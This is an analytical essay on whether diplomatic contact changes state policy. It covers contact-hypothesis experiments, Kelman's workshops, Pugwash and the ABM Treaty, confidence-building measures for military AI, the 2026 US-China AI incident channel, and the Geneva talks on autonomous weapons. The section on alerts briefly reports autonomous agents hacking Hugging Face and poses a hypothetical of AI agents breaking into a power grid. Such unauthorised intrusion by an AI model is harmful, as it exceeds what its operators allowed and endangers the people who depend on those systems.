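In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed a broader version of the same idea, that contact between groups reduces prejudice when their members meet as equals, share goals, cooperate and have the support of authorities. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies, with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. People with more contact were less prejudiced, by about 0.4 standard deviations. That is enough to move someone from the middle of a group to being less prejudiced than about two-thirds of it. Contact seemed to help even where Allport's conditions were missing.

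Only 5 percent of those studies were experiments. Most were surveys, which may overstate the effect of contact because people who already like another group tend to seek its company. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, therefore kept only studies that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. The average effect across the 27 that qualified was 0.39, and 24 of them found a positive effect. But the larger studies found weaker effects, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The average was only 0.016 in the three studies whose researchers had committed to an analysis in advance. No study of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25.

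Researchers have since run many more trials, and about half of the newer ones involve adults whose average age is above 25. Lowe (2025) tracked down the results of 41 experiments that had been registered in advance, with 39,623 participants. His paper, *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, estimates an average effect of 0.08, which is like raising the share of people who give a favourable answer from 50 to 54 percent. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) estimates 0.29 from 61 papers, but 0.15 from registered studies alone. Part of the remaining gap arises because Lowe counted only the outcomes that researchers had named beforehand as important. Someone planning a new programme should probably expect an effect of around 0.1, and Lowe's estimates imply roughly a one in four chance that the programme would do harm.

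Better-designed programmes do not clearly have larger effects. In Lowe's data, long, in-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions had an average effect of only 0.05. But experiments that vary one of the conditions tend to find that it helps. In Mexico, for instance, supporters of rival parties became more tolerant after working together on a short task, whether or not they had equal status, but the improvement lasted only among those with equal status.

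The more troubling finding for diplomacy is that, in the same experiments, effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the other group as a whole were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the particular people met. A delegate may come home trusting a Chinese officer they met without thinking any differently about China.

### What was left months later

Most of this research measures people during the contact or just after it ends. Of the 209 results Clochard collected, only 44 came from more than a month afterwards. The studies of groups in actual conflict are therefore worth examining individually, even though some lack random assignment. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) followed up a workshop held during Sri Lanka's civil war for young Sri Lankans of different ethnicities. *Befriending the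 enemy* (Schroeder and Risen, 2016) studied 279 Jewish Israeli and Palestinian teenagers at Seeds of Peace, a summer camp in Maine. *Estimating the effect of intergroup contact over years* (Asimovic, Ditlmann and Samii, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 138 children in a sports programme for Jewish and Arab youth in Israel. Lowe describes two further trials, from Iraq and Norway.

| Programme | Contact | When measured | Result |
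|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lankan workshop (Malhotra and Liyanage) | Four days | About a year later | More empathy for the other ethnicity than in two comparison groups |
| Seeds of Peace (Schroeder and Risen) | Three weeks | 9 to 12 months later | Attitudes 0.26 standard deviations above the starting point, after gains of 0.42 to 0.73 at camp |
| Iraqi football teams (Lowe) | Christians in mixed teams with Muslims | Six months later | Christians 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but no detectable change off the field |
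| Norwegian army (Lowe) | Men sharing rooms with women for eight weeks | Six months later | An earlier shift towards egalitarian views had gone |
| Israeli sports programme (Asimovic and colleagues) | Five to eight joint practices | End of the first season | No detectable effect |

Seeds of Peace is the closest of these to a delegation, since the Israeli government selected its own campers and organisers chose teenagers for their leadership potential. The campers who answered the later survey had gained 0.67 points on a seven-point scale at the 2011 camp and kept 0.26 points. In 2012 they gained 0.52 and kept 0.24. More than half of the improvement disappeared within a year of their return home, where they heard a different account from their families and the news. The true loss may have been larger, because only 86 of 157 campers replied, including about a third of the Palestinians, and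 those who replied had started out more positive. Schroeder and Risen also had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of the camp from that of other events that year.

Repetition may help. Asimovic and colleagues combined their trial with surveys of 645 participants, some of whom had stayed in the programme for two or three years. They estimated that participants became willing to be closer to the other group, but the estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. There was clearer evidence that by the third year children, mainly Jewish boys, more often defended the other side's point of view when talking to their own side. How often they did this is about the closest the contact literature comes to a measure of transfer. The programme did not make children noticeably more willing to rebuke aggression by their own side. All the multi-year figures assume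 that the researchers could adjust for differences between the children in the trial and those in the surveys.

How participants are grouped seems to matter too. *When “Enemies” Become Close* (White, Schroeder and Risen, 2021), which used seven years of data from the same camp, found that putting two teenagers in the same activity group did more to promote friendship if they came from opposite sides of the conflict than if they came from the same side. A forum that wants its delegates to know each other might get more from small mixed working groups than from another plenary.

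### From campers to instructed diplomats

The experiments may not show how meetings affect diplomats. Unlike campers, who speak for themselves, diplomats work from instructions, as everyone in the room knows, and their friendliness may be part of the job. The experiments also measure liking, comfort and willingness to mix rather than trust between states. A diplomat can enjoy a counterpart's company for ten years and still think the counterpart's government is preparing a first strike. Diplomats also probably have less prejudice to lose, because they have spent their working lives among foreigners.

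Delegates also do different things together, and two delegations arguing over a paragraph on human control of weapons are in some ways more like opponents than team-mates. In an earlier trial, Lowe assigned Indian men of different castes to cricket teams. Playing on the same team had strong positive effects on how they behaved towards other castes. Playing against each other seemed to have negative effects, though he could not estimate them precisely.

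The median programme in Lowe's review gave people one hour of contact, and half the programmes involved meeting only one member of the other group. A delegate to a UN working group may see the same thirty people for several weeks a year, so the experiments could understate the effect of long acquaintance. They could also be measuring the wrong thing altogether. No one has run a trial that would settle this, because governments don't assign diplomats to forums at random.

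### Kelman's workshops

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman designed his meetings to influence governments as well as the people who attended. Building on the work of John Burton, he spent more than three decades developing what he called interactive problem solving, mostly with Israelis and Palestinians. A typical workshop brought together three to six politically influential people from each side for a few days of private talks chaired by social scientists. Participants were not allowed to bargain or try to win arguments about history. Each side first explained its needs and fears until the other could describe them accurately. The participants then worked out what kind of solution would meet both sides' needs, and only after that discussed the political obstacles at home.

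Kelman and Cohen, in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, recognised early on that the conditions that help people change their views may conflict with those that get the change into policy. Someone with no official role can think aloud, admit doubts and drop a position, but may have no way of reaching a minister. A serving official has that access but can't safely do any of those things. Kelman compromised by inviting people close to power but outside it, such as parliamentarians, advisers, editors and retired officers. He also worried that if participants became too attached to each other, their own side would stop listening to them, so he wanted the coalition between them to remain uneasy.

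Several Palestinians from a workshop that met repeatedly from 1990 joined the official negotiating teams when talks opened in 1991, and some of the Israelis took government posts after the Labour Party won the 1992 election. Demirdöğen, in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, credits the workshops with influence on the period before the 1993 Oslo agreement. Kriesberg credits a wider range of mediators, from American presidents to unofficial facilitators with few resources, each useful at different stages. His account seems more plausible, given how many channels were open at the time. Kelman is also a main source for claims that his own workshops succeeded, and no one can observe what would have happened without them.

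### Four routes into policy

A changed view can reach a government by several routes, and they differ in how much they depend on the person who changed.

The most common route is the briefing, in which a delegate comes home and writes a report. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders give great weight to their own impressions of a foreign counterpart, but they may not give as much weight to somebody else's. A superior who reads that the Russians seemed sincere has to decide whether the delegate judged them well or was deceived. Reports convey facts better than impressions. "Their system needs four minutes to classify a launch" means much the same in a cable as it did in conversation.

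A participant may instead take office, as participants in Kelman's workshops did, and then no one has to relay what they learned to the government. This is probably the strongest way for meetings to influence governments, but organisers have little control over who takes office.

A third route is a draft text that officials can use without its authors present. Even officials who distrust the talks can copy a paragraph from it. The last route is the network of people who know whom to call. It may be most useful in a crisis, when there is no time to build one, but it lasts only as long as its members stay in touch with each other and close to their governments.

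### Soviet scientists and the case against missile shields

In the early 1960s Soviet leaders saw missile defence as obviously good and were building a system around Moscow. Some American scientists who had worked on the problem had concluded the opposite. They reasoned that an attacker can add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors, so missile defence mainly encourages the other side to build more missiles.

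The Americans made this case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists that began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued for limits on missile defence. The Soviet participants disagreed, and the argument continued at later conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, where Paul Doty of Harvard led the American side.

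Official policy did not change for several years. When President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin still rejected the idea that defences were the problem. A year later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. Talks began in 1969, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

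Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues from interviews and Soviet archives that the scientists' meetings helped bring about this reversal. The Communist Party approved the Soviet participants' travel and expected reports from them, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. These official ties limited what the participants could say abroad but gave them an audience at home. Evangelista also thinks the structure of the two governments mattered. Outsiders could rarely reach the Soviet leadership, but an idea that did reach it could become policy without a fight in a legislature. In Washington, outsiders had more ways to influence policy, but one part of the government could undo what they had achieved through another.

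Emanuel Adler argues in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control around 1960 and then spread it to Soviet experts, so the two governments eventually had common concepts to negotiate with. Political leaders adopted the ideas when it suited them.

Sceptics can explain the treaty without the Pugwash meetings. The Moscow system had serious technical problems, and both countries were developing missiles with several warheads, which would make any shield easier to overwhelm. Johnson approved an American shield in September 1967, and the Senate voted to keep funding it in June 1968, in the same week as the Soviet announcement. A planner in Moscow who had never heard of Pugwash could have concluded that it was better to stop a race the United States was likely to win. The Soviet Union was also catching up in long-range missiles,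 so it could accept limits without being locked into an inferior position.

Some of the evidence fits both accounts. In July 1967 the weapons designer Andrei Sakharov urged the Soviet leadership in a letter to accept the American offer of a halt to missile defences. His letter shows that the argument had support inside the Soviet weapons establishment. But Sakharov did not attend Pugwash meetings and could have worked out the physics himself.

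Self-interest explains fairly well why Moscow wanted an agreement by 1968, but less well how Soviet officials developed a detailed case for limiting defences after years of insisting that only offensive weapons were dangerous. The meetings probably sped up this change and made the negotiation easier, but there is no good evidence that the treaty would have failed without them.

The Soviets also didn't need to trust the United States much to accept the argument. It corrected a belief about how the United States would react to a Soviet shield, and a general who thought the Americans were thoroughly hostile had even more reason to accept it. Soviet conduct afterwards also suggests that Moscow was only partly persuaded. It kept its own system, as the treaty allowed, and later built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that it admitted in 1989 was a violation.

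### Where transfer breaks

Staff rotation steadily breaks up the relationships between delegates. Suppose that one delegate in three changes jobs every year. After three years, about 30 percent of the original delegates are still in place. A relationship lasts only if both people stay, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or about 9 percent. Two delegations of five people start with 25 possible friendships between them and have about two left. Non-officials tend to stay longer, which is one advantage of the unofficial dialogues on AI, but the officials they brief keep changing. Belief fades even when nobody leaves, and rotation makes it fade faster.

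Participants can also meet distrust when they return. In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's internal security subcommittee published an analysis of Pugwash that treated it largely as an outlet for Soviet propaganda. From 1986 until January 1993, Israeli law made most meetings with officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization a crime. Such suspicion is sometimes reasonable, because hostile governments do use dialogues to influence people. As a result, the delegates who have changed most, and so have the most to report, give the reports that look least reliable.

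Elections can bring participants into government and later remove them. The 1992 election that put some of Kelman's participants into office also brought in Yossi Beilin, the deputy foreign minister who backed the secret talks in Norway. In November 1995 an Israeli opposed to the Oslo agreement assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, and in May 1996 Benjamin Netanyahu, a leading critic of the agreement, narrowly won power. Most of the people now in charge had taken no part in the years of talks and were not persuaded by them.

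A treaty can preserve an idea for longer. The ABM Treaty outlasted the Soviet leaders who signed it and the Soviet Union, but it let either party leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, over Russian objections, and the United States left the following June.

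## Confidence-building measures for AI

Confidence-building measures are routines, such as a telephone line that two ministries test every week or a form that one of them fills in every April. Like treaties, they can continue under officials who never attended the talks that produced them. They also let other states see whether a government keeps its commitments. For example, if a government has promised two weeks' notice of large exercises, other states can see several times a year whether it gives that notice.

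States used confidence-building measures before the term existed. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included voluntary notice of major military activities. Puscas (2024), in a study for the UN research institute UNIDIR, sorts such measures by whether they supply information, help officials deal with each other, or limit what forces may do. In multilateral talks, states have promoted limits less often than the other two kinds. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, separates measures on capabilities, such as data exchange, from measures on behaviour, such as crisis hotlines. Measures on behaviour look like the better place to start with AI, since outsiders can see what a force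 does more easily than what its software can do.

### What each measure gives away

Proposals for AI mostly recombine the eight measures in this table.

| Measure | What states exchange | What a rival can learn | How a state could fake it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing doctrine and weapons-review procedures | Policies, review steps, responsible offices | Who must approve a weapon, and under which rules | Publish one policy and follow another | Little, if officials leave out particular systems |
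| Sharing test methods | Test designs, standards, lessons learned | What the state treats as a failure | Share the easy tests and hide bad results | Conditions in which its systems fail |
| Notifying exercises or deployments | Dates, places, types of system | That a movement is probably not an attack | Use a real exercise as cover | Locations and readiness |
| Reporting incidents | What went wrong and what the state did about it | Whether harm was accidental | Call an attack a malfunction | Flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
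| Naming points of contact | Names, numbers, duty hours | Whom to call | Name someone with no authority | Almost nothing |
| Hotlines | Urgent messages between leaders or commanders | What the other side says it intends | Lie, or leave the phone ringing | How much the caller knows |
| Joint exercises | Responses to an invented crisis | How the other side's officials read events | Send people with a script | Real thresholds for retaliation |
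| Declaring human control over nuclear use | A promise | What the state will say in public | Make the promise and delegate anyway | Nothing |

The Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, shows what a rival can learn from reading doctrine. The directive requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A Chinese analyst can learn from it which offices have to agree and when the review can be waived, but not how often that has happened.

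Sharing test methods has an unusual advantage, because each side benefits if the other's safeguards work. If a Chinese air-defence system mistook an American airliner for a missile, both governments would have a problem, so American engineers would have a reason to explain honestly how they look for such errors. But an army that learns to test well can also field its weapons sooner, and an enemy could use a list of failed tests to plan an attack.

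Notification works best for things that other states can see. A navy could announce that its uncrewed boats will patrol certain waters next week and turn away from any ship that comes within a mile, and its neighbours could then watch whether the boats do so. Notification works badly for a software update that changes how the same boats choose targets. Joint exercises can simply be officials sitting around a table and working through an invented crisis, as states do to practise using the UN's directory of cyber contacts.

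The declaration on nuclear weapons is the easiest measure to adopt but also the hardest to check. The United States and China each affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording does not cover software that detects a launch and recommends a response. Such software could leave a president with a few minutes to decide and only one option to consider. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and recommends that the two countries look for red lines both can accept.

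At a workshop in May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from states in every UN regional group to score ten suggested confidence-building measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. Writing a national AI strategy was the most acceptable, at 3.7, and scored 3.3 for impact. Agreeing on principles or limits for particular high-risk uses scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that could escalate scored well on both, with 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. A new UN expert group on confidence-building measures came last on both, with 2.5 and 2.7. One view at the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

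Puscas presents the scores as illustrative, so a gap of a tenth of a point means little. But the general pattern is plausible, with delegates most comfortable with a document that each government can write by itself and wary of one that would bind them.

### Four models to copy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made an early case for these measures in *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures* (2021), arguing to an American audience that Washington should take the lead. That year Horowitz and Paul Scharre also proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. Under such an agreement, two rivals would regulate encounters that both want to survive, without having to disclose how their systems work.

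Puscas starts from what a broad group of states might accept. Her list of measures ranges from national strategies to a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and she leaves states to choose among them. Many states at the workshop wanted training and expertise, because they do not build military AI and cannot assess other countries' claims about it. The request is reasonable, but meeting it would do little to change what American and Chinese planners believe about each other, which is a drawback of starting from such a broad group. Puscas also offers a useful precedent for starting early, since states developed measures for outer space without ever agreeing on what a space weapon is.

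Romansky draws on the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a law that sorts civilian uses of AI by risk. She recommends that talks on military AI focus on specific risks instead of general principles, include companies and researchers, and invest in an oversight body that gathers information. Sorting by risk would help states decide which incidents or systems to report. The oversight body would be harder to copy, because nobody can fine the Chinese or American armed forces for withholding information, as the EU can fine companies. The Act also exempts military systems, so it offers no experience of governments reporting on their own weapons.

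Miotto adapts the Vienna Document, the European agreement under which states exchange military data, announce large exercises and receive observers. This is the most demanding and specific of these models, but also the hardest to fit to software, because the original depends on counting. The 1999 version allowed a state no more than one exercise in three years with over 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. AI has no obvious equivalent unit to count. Counting autonomous vehicles would miss the software that advises commanders, and counting computers would include civilian ones. The Vienna Document also requires a state to demonstrate each new type of major weapon within a year of deploying it. If a new model on an old drone counted as a new type, states might have to hold demonstrations for each other every month. If it did not, the most important changes would go unreported.

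### Checking software

Suppose a government declares that none of its armed drones can fire without a person's approval. An inspector would have to confirm that the software they are shown contains the approval step, that the drones in service run the same software, and that nobody changes it after the inspection. The inspector would also need to know whether the operator considers each request to fire or approves them all automatically.

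A state can publish a cryptographic hash of an armed drone's software without publishing the software itself. The hash is a short fingerprint that would change if a single character of the program were altered. After an accident, the state could give the program to an inquiry to check against the published hash. A match would not prove that the drone was running that program when it fired. The inquiry would need to examine the drone itself, or tamper-resistant hardware inside it, to establish that, and few air forces would let a rival inspect either.

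A successful demonstration is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If observers watch a system handle 20 targets without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 trials without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those of the trials, and the host could have installed special software for the demonstration.

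Unverified assurances can reduce trust even between honest states. Romansky points out that developers often cannot tell how an AI system reached its output, so a government may sincerely vouch for a system that then behaves differently. Nobody checks the yearly forms on laboratories that states are supposed to submit under the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Puscas, states submit them irregularly and sometimes make errors because an official ran out of time or two agencies failed to coordinate. A rival that spots a discrepancy can't easily tell whether it is a mistake or a cover-up.

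Supporters of unverified measures argue that many of them work without inspection, and this is true of some. Under some measures, a state has little to gain from lying. For example, a navy that reports false positions for its uncrewed boats risks losing them. Under others, events soon expose a lie, as when satellites show that an announced exercise never took place. Contact points and hotlines are useful even between governments that assume the worst about each other, because a commander who doubts the caller may still prefer an explanation to guessing.

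The declaration on nuclear control has none of these advantages. A state that had delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine would gain by denying it, and other states would probably never find out. The promise is also worth nothing to a government that does not believe it. Published doctrine is slightly more credible, because journalists and legislators can sometimes catch a democratic government breaking its own rules. Most of the remaining measures build predictability rather than trust.

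### The US-China incident channel

Washington and Beijing began setting up a measure of this kind in 2026, after an earlier attempt had lapsed. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The newsletter Geopolitechs described the result as very limited consensus and no agreement. According to Brookings, an American research organisation, the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the channel did not continue after the US administration changed. Writing in September, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held no official talks on AI for more than two years.

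Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

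Accounts differ on whether China and the United States reached an agreement in September, mostly because they describe different days. Reports from 20 and 21 September describe a proposal. Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that the two countries "also agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this passage. Beijing had not yet commented when the first stories appeared, including *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xinhua published Beijing's own list a day later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with an almost identical sentence about the channel.

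The two texts differ in small ways. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November, while in the Chinese text they agreed to establish it and hold an exchange "in" November. The American text also calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. None of these differences affects the channel. Both governments agreed in September to create one, but neither announced that it was working.

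Bessent described the plan again in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, and the wider dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech and noted that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

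The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts do not match. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no such agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and neither leader mentions weapons or the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails without saying what they are. On the same day, Trump spoke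 against global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's claim, and China may have accepted the principle in private. But the public evidence for a military agreement is one American official's description, and he described it in two ways. At one point in the interview the rule covered "any military decisions", and at another it covered only the launch of a "major military operation". A missile shield that chooses its own targets in the last minutes of an attack, as Golden Dome might, would break the broader rule but might well comply with the narrower one. It is also unclear whether the dialogue's promised November round took place as a separate meeting.

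### What an alert would prove

The channel's value depends heavily on when a warning arrives. Suppose that AI agents built by an American company break into a Chinese power company's network, and that officials in Beijing see a 30 percent chance that the break-in was an accident. A similar incident happened in July 2026, when 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

If Washington calls after Beijing has found the intruding agents and says the intrusion was an accident, the call is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. With the likelihoods used earlier for a friendly statement, 0.9 and 0.8, Beijing's belief in an accident rises to 33 percent. The call is stronger evidence if Washington makes it before Beijing finds the agents and hands over the details needed to shut them out, because few attackers would wreck their own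 operation. If Washington would manage such a warning in half of all real accidents but would send one in only 5 percent of deliberate attacks, Beijing's belief rises to 81 percent.

But once a channel exists, Beijing will expect a call, so silence becomes evidence of hostility. With the same numbers, Beijing's estimate of the chance that an incident was an accident falls from 30 percent to 18 percent if no warning comes. Yet Washington may be silent because the company has not noticed the incident or has not reported it. If the two governments announce a channel but do not connect it to the firms that build AI, they could make some accidents more dangerous.

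### What is unsettled

In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space suggested that, for any confidence-building measure, states ask who will carry it out, what exactly they will do, when and how they will do it, and how others could confirm it. As of early December 2026, the public texts on the US-China channel contained almost none of these details.

Neither text defines an incident. In September Bessent spoke of a threat to national security, which could mean a runaway cyberattack, a military drone that strays over a border, or a stolen model. A low threshold for reporting would overwhelm the people on duty with trivial alerts, while a high one would produce the misleading silences described above. Each government would also have to decide how much to disclose about a flaw that was still open, since its rival might exploit it. That worry has a real basis, because the United States formally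 accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, also in September.

The proposal is equally vague about who would staff the channel. Bessent and He, whose talks produced it, run economic policy. The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to the Chinese list of results from September. If an AI-controlled aircraft crashed into a Chinese ship, the call could go through either channel or both, and the two accounts might differ. Companies would usually be the first to know about a civilian incident, but they have no announced role, as Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the channel would need designated contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures. He also thought it could work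 without strategic trust, because it is based on vulnerabilities that the two countries share.

No public commitment obliges the United States or China to answer an alert, investigate it or help. Past experience is discouraging. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In both cases the equipment worked, but Chinese leaders apparently preferred not to talk while they were angry or undecided. A new line for AI incidents would not change that preference by itself, though junior officials with standing permission to exchange facts might still talk when their leaders would not.

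The channel may be more likely to last if it becomes routine. The Geneva dialogue of 2024 ended with the administration that had held it, and the new arrangement relies heavily on Trump, Xi and Bessent. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that draws on lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can continue when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from attending. Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, but the officers met again in April 2024 under the old agreement and did not have to negotiate a new one.

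## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Diplomats have met in Geneva since 2014 for UN talks on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia, China and India were all still taking part in 2026. The Geneva talks are not as old as the US-China maritime talks, but they have had more time than any others on military AI to change what states believe about one another. A second set of UN talks, which the General Assembly created to cover military AI in general, began in June 2026.

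### Twelve years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts landmines, blinding lasers and a few other weapons through separate protocols. Its parties first held informal meetings on autonomous weapons, then created the group of governmental experts (GGE) in 2016 and endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. According to these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

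In 2023 the parties asked the group for the elements of a possible agreement. The next year its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of comments. Le Poidevin reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) that the group had until September 2026 to agree on a text, which would not be binding but could lead to negotiations on rules.

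In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory committee of the parties a week after the group finished. He counted 30 days of formal meetings over three years and said the rolling text had helped delegations move beyond "political positioning" to legal, military and technical questions, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He was praising his own method, but the claim is plausible. Delegations that are given a draft have to name the words they can't accept instead of just reading out their national positions, and others will usually ask why.

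### How a session works

The group met for two weeks a year. Governments sent working papers beforehand, the chair circulated a draft, and delegates went through it section by section. The Red Cross, academics and campaigners were also present. The chair could rewrite the draft during the week. In September 2025, for example, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a new version of the first section for Thursday's debate, and on Friday delegates turned to wording from the Red Cross, as Varella described in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (2025).

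Some work happens between sessions. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, covered an online meeting that January at which the chair explained his latest changes to observers. The parties also formally oversee the group through an annual meeting, which can be perfunctory. The November 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

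On Thursday 3 September 2026, the group had a day and a half left to finish. The secretariat emailed a revised draft that morning, and in den Bosch explained the changes one paragraph at a time (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). He had dropped one paragraph because delegations could not agree on a verb. Some would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, in a document that was not a treaty. In den Bosch thought "should" might make existing legal duties sound optional.

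Fifteen states gave their first reactions before lunch. South Korea said the group had reached its destination. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted losing the deleted paragraph but could accept the draft without it. Switzerland called the draft the minimum it could accept and set three tests: whether the text was legally sound, whether it kept prohibitions separate from regulations, and whether it gave a good enough basis for the next phase. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction that still needed fine-tuning. The US delegate applied the Swiss tests and said the draft seemed to meet the second and third. He said the remaining task was to state the law correctly, which he described as "really a technical exercise".

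The chair left four paragraphs, mainly about the role of humans, out of the afternoon's reading and moved them to an informal meeting that evening. A single objection can block the final text, so delegations that want a strong text have to bargain with the states least willing to accept one.

### Human control from draft to draft

Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons since 2013. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Geneva texts have moved between these two ideas.

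| Text | What it said about the human role |
|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | People keep responsibility for decisions, within a "chain of human command and control" |
| Expert group's report, 2023 | States should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration and area of its use, and train its operators |
| Rolling text, September 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" |
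| Rolling text, March 2026 | Responsibility cannot pass to machines, and a "chain of human command and control" is still there |
| Final report, September 2026 | Compliance with the law requires "control and human judgment", with an explanation of how people exercise them |

The 2025 phrase combined the American word with the campaigners' word, and "context-appropriate" left open how much of either a situation required. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates spent part of that September's session debating what the phrase meant. The March 2026 draft contains ideas about responsibility and command that go back to 2019. *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, discusses them.

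In the final version, the chair and the US delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment". "Human" describes only the judgment, so "control" might also cover limits built into the weapon. Italy added that people could exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly". This wording could be acceptable to a government that has an officer approve every strike, and probably also to one whose commander sets the weapon's limits in the morning and lets it search for targets all day.

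The wording therefore changed more than the positions did. A week after the session, Russia told the parties that its position "remains unchanged". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own forms of control, while Austria still wanted a treaty.

India and the United States moved in opposite directions over these years. India was one of five states that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the United Nations. It was not among the six opponents in 2025, and in September 2026 it called the agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation", though it wanted more time for deliberation before any negotiation. The United States was not among the opponents in 2023 but was in 2025. Both governments had attended the same meetings for years, so the meetings are a poor explanation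 for either change.

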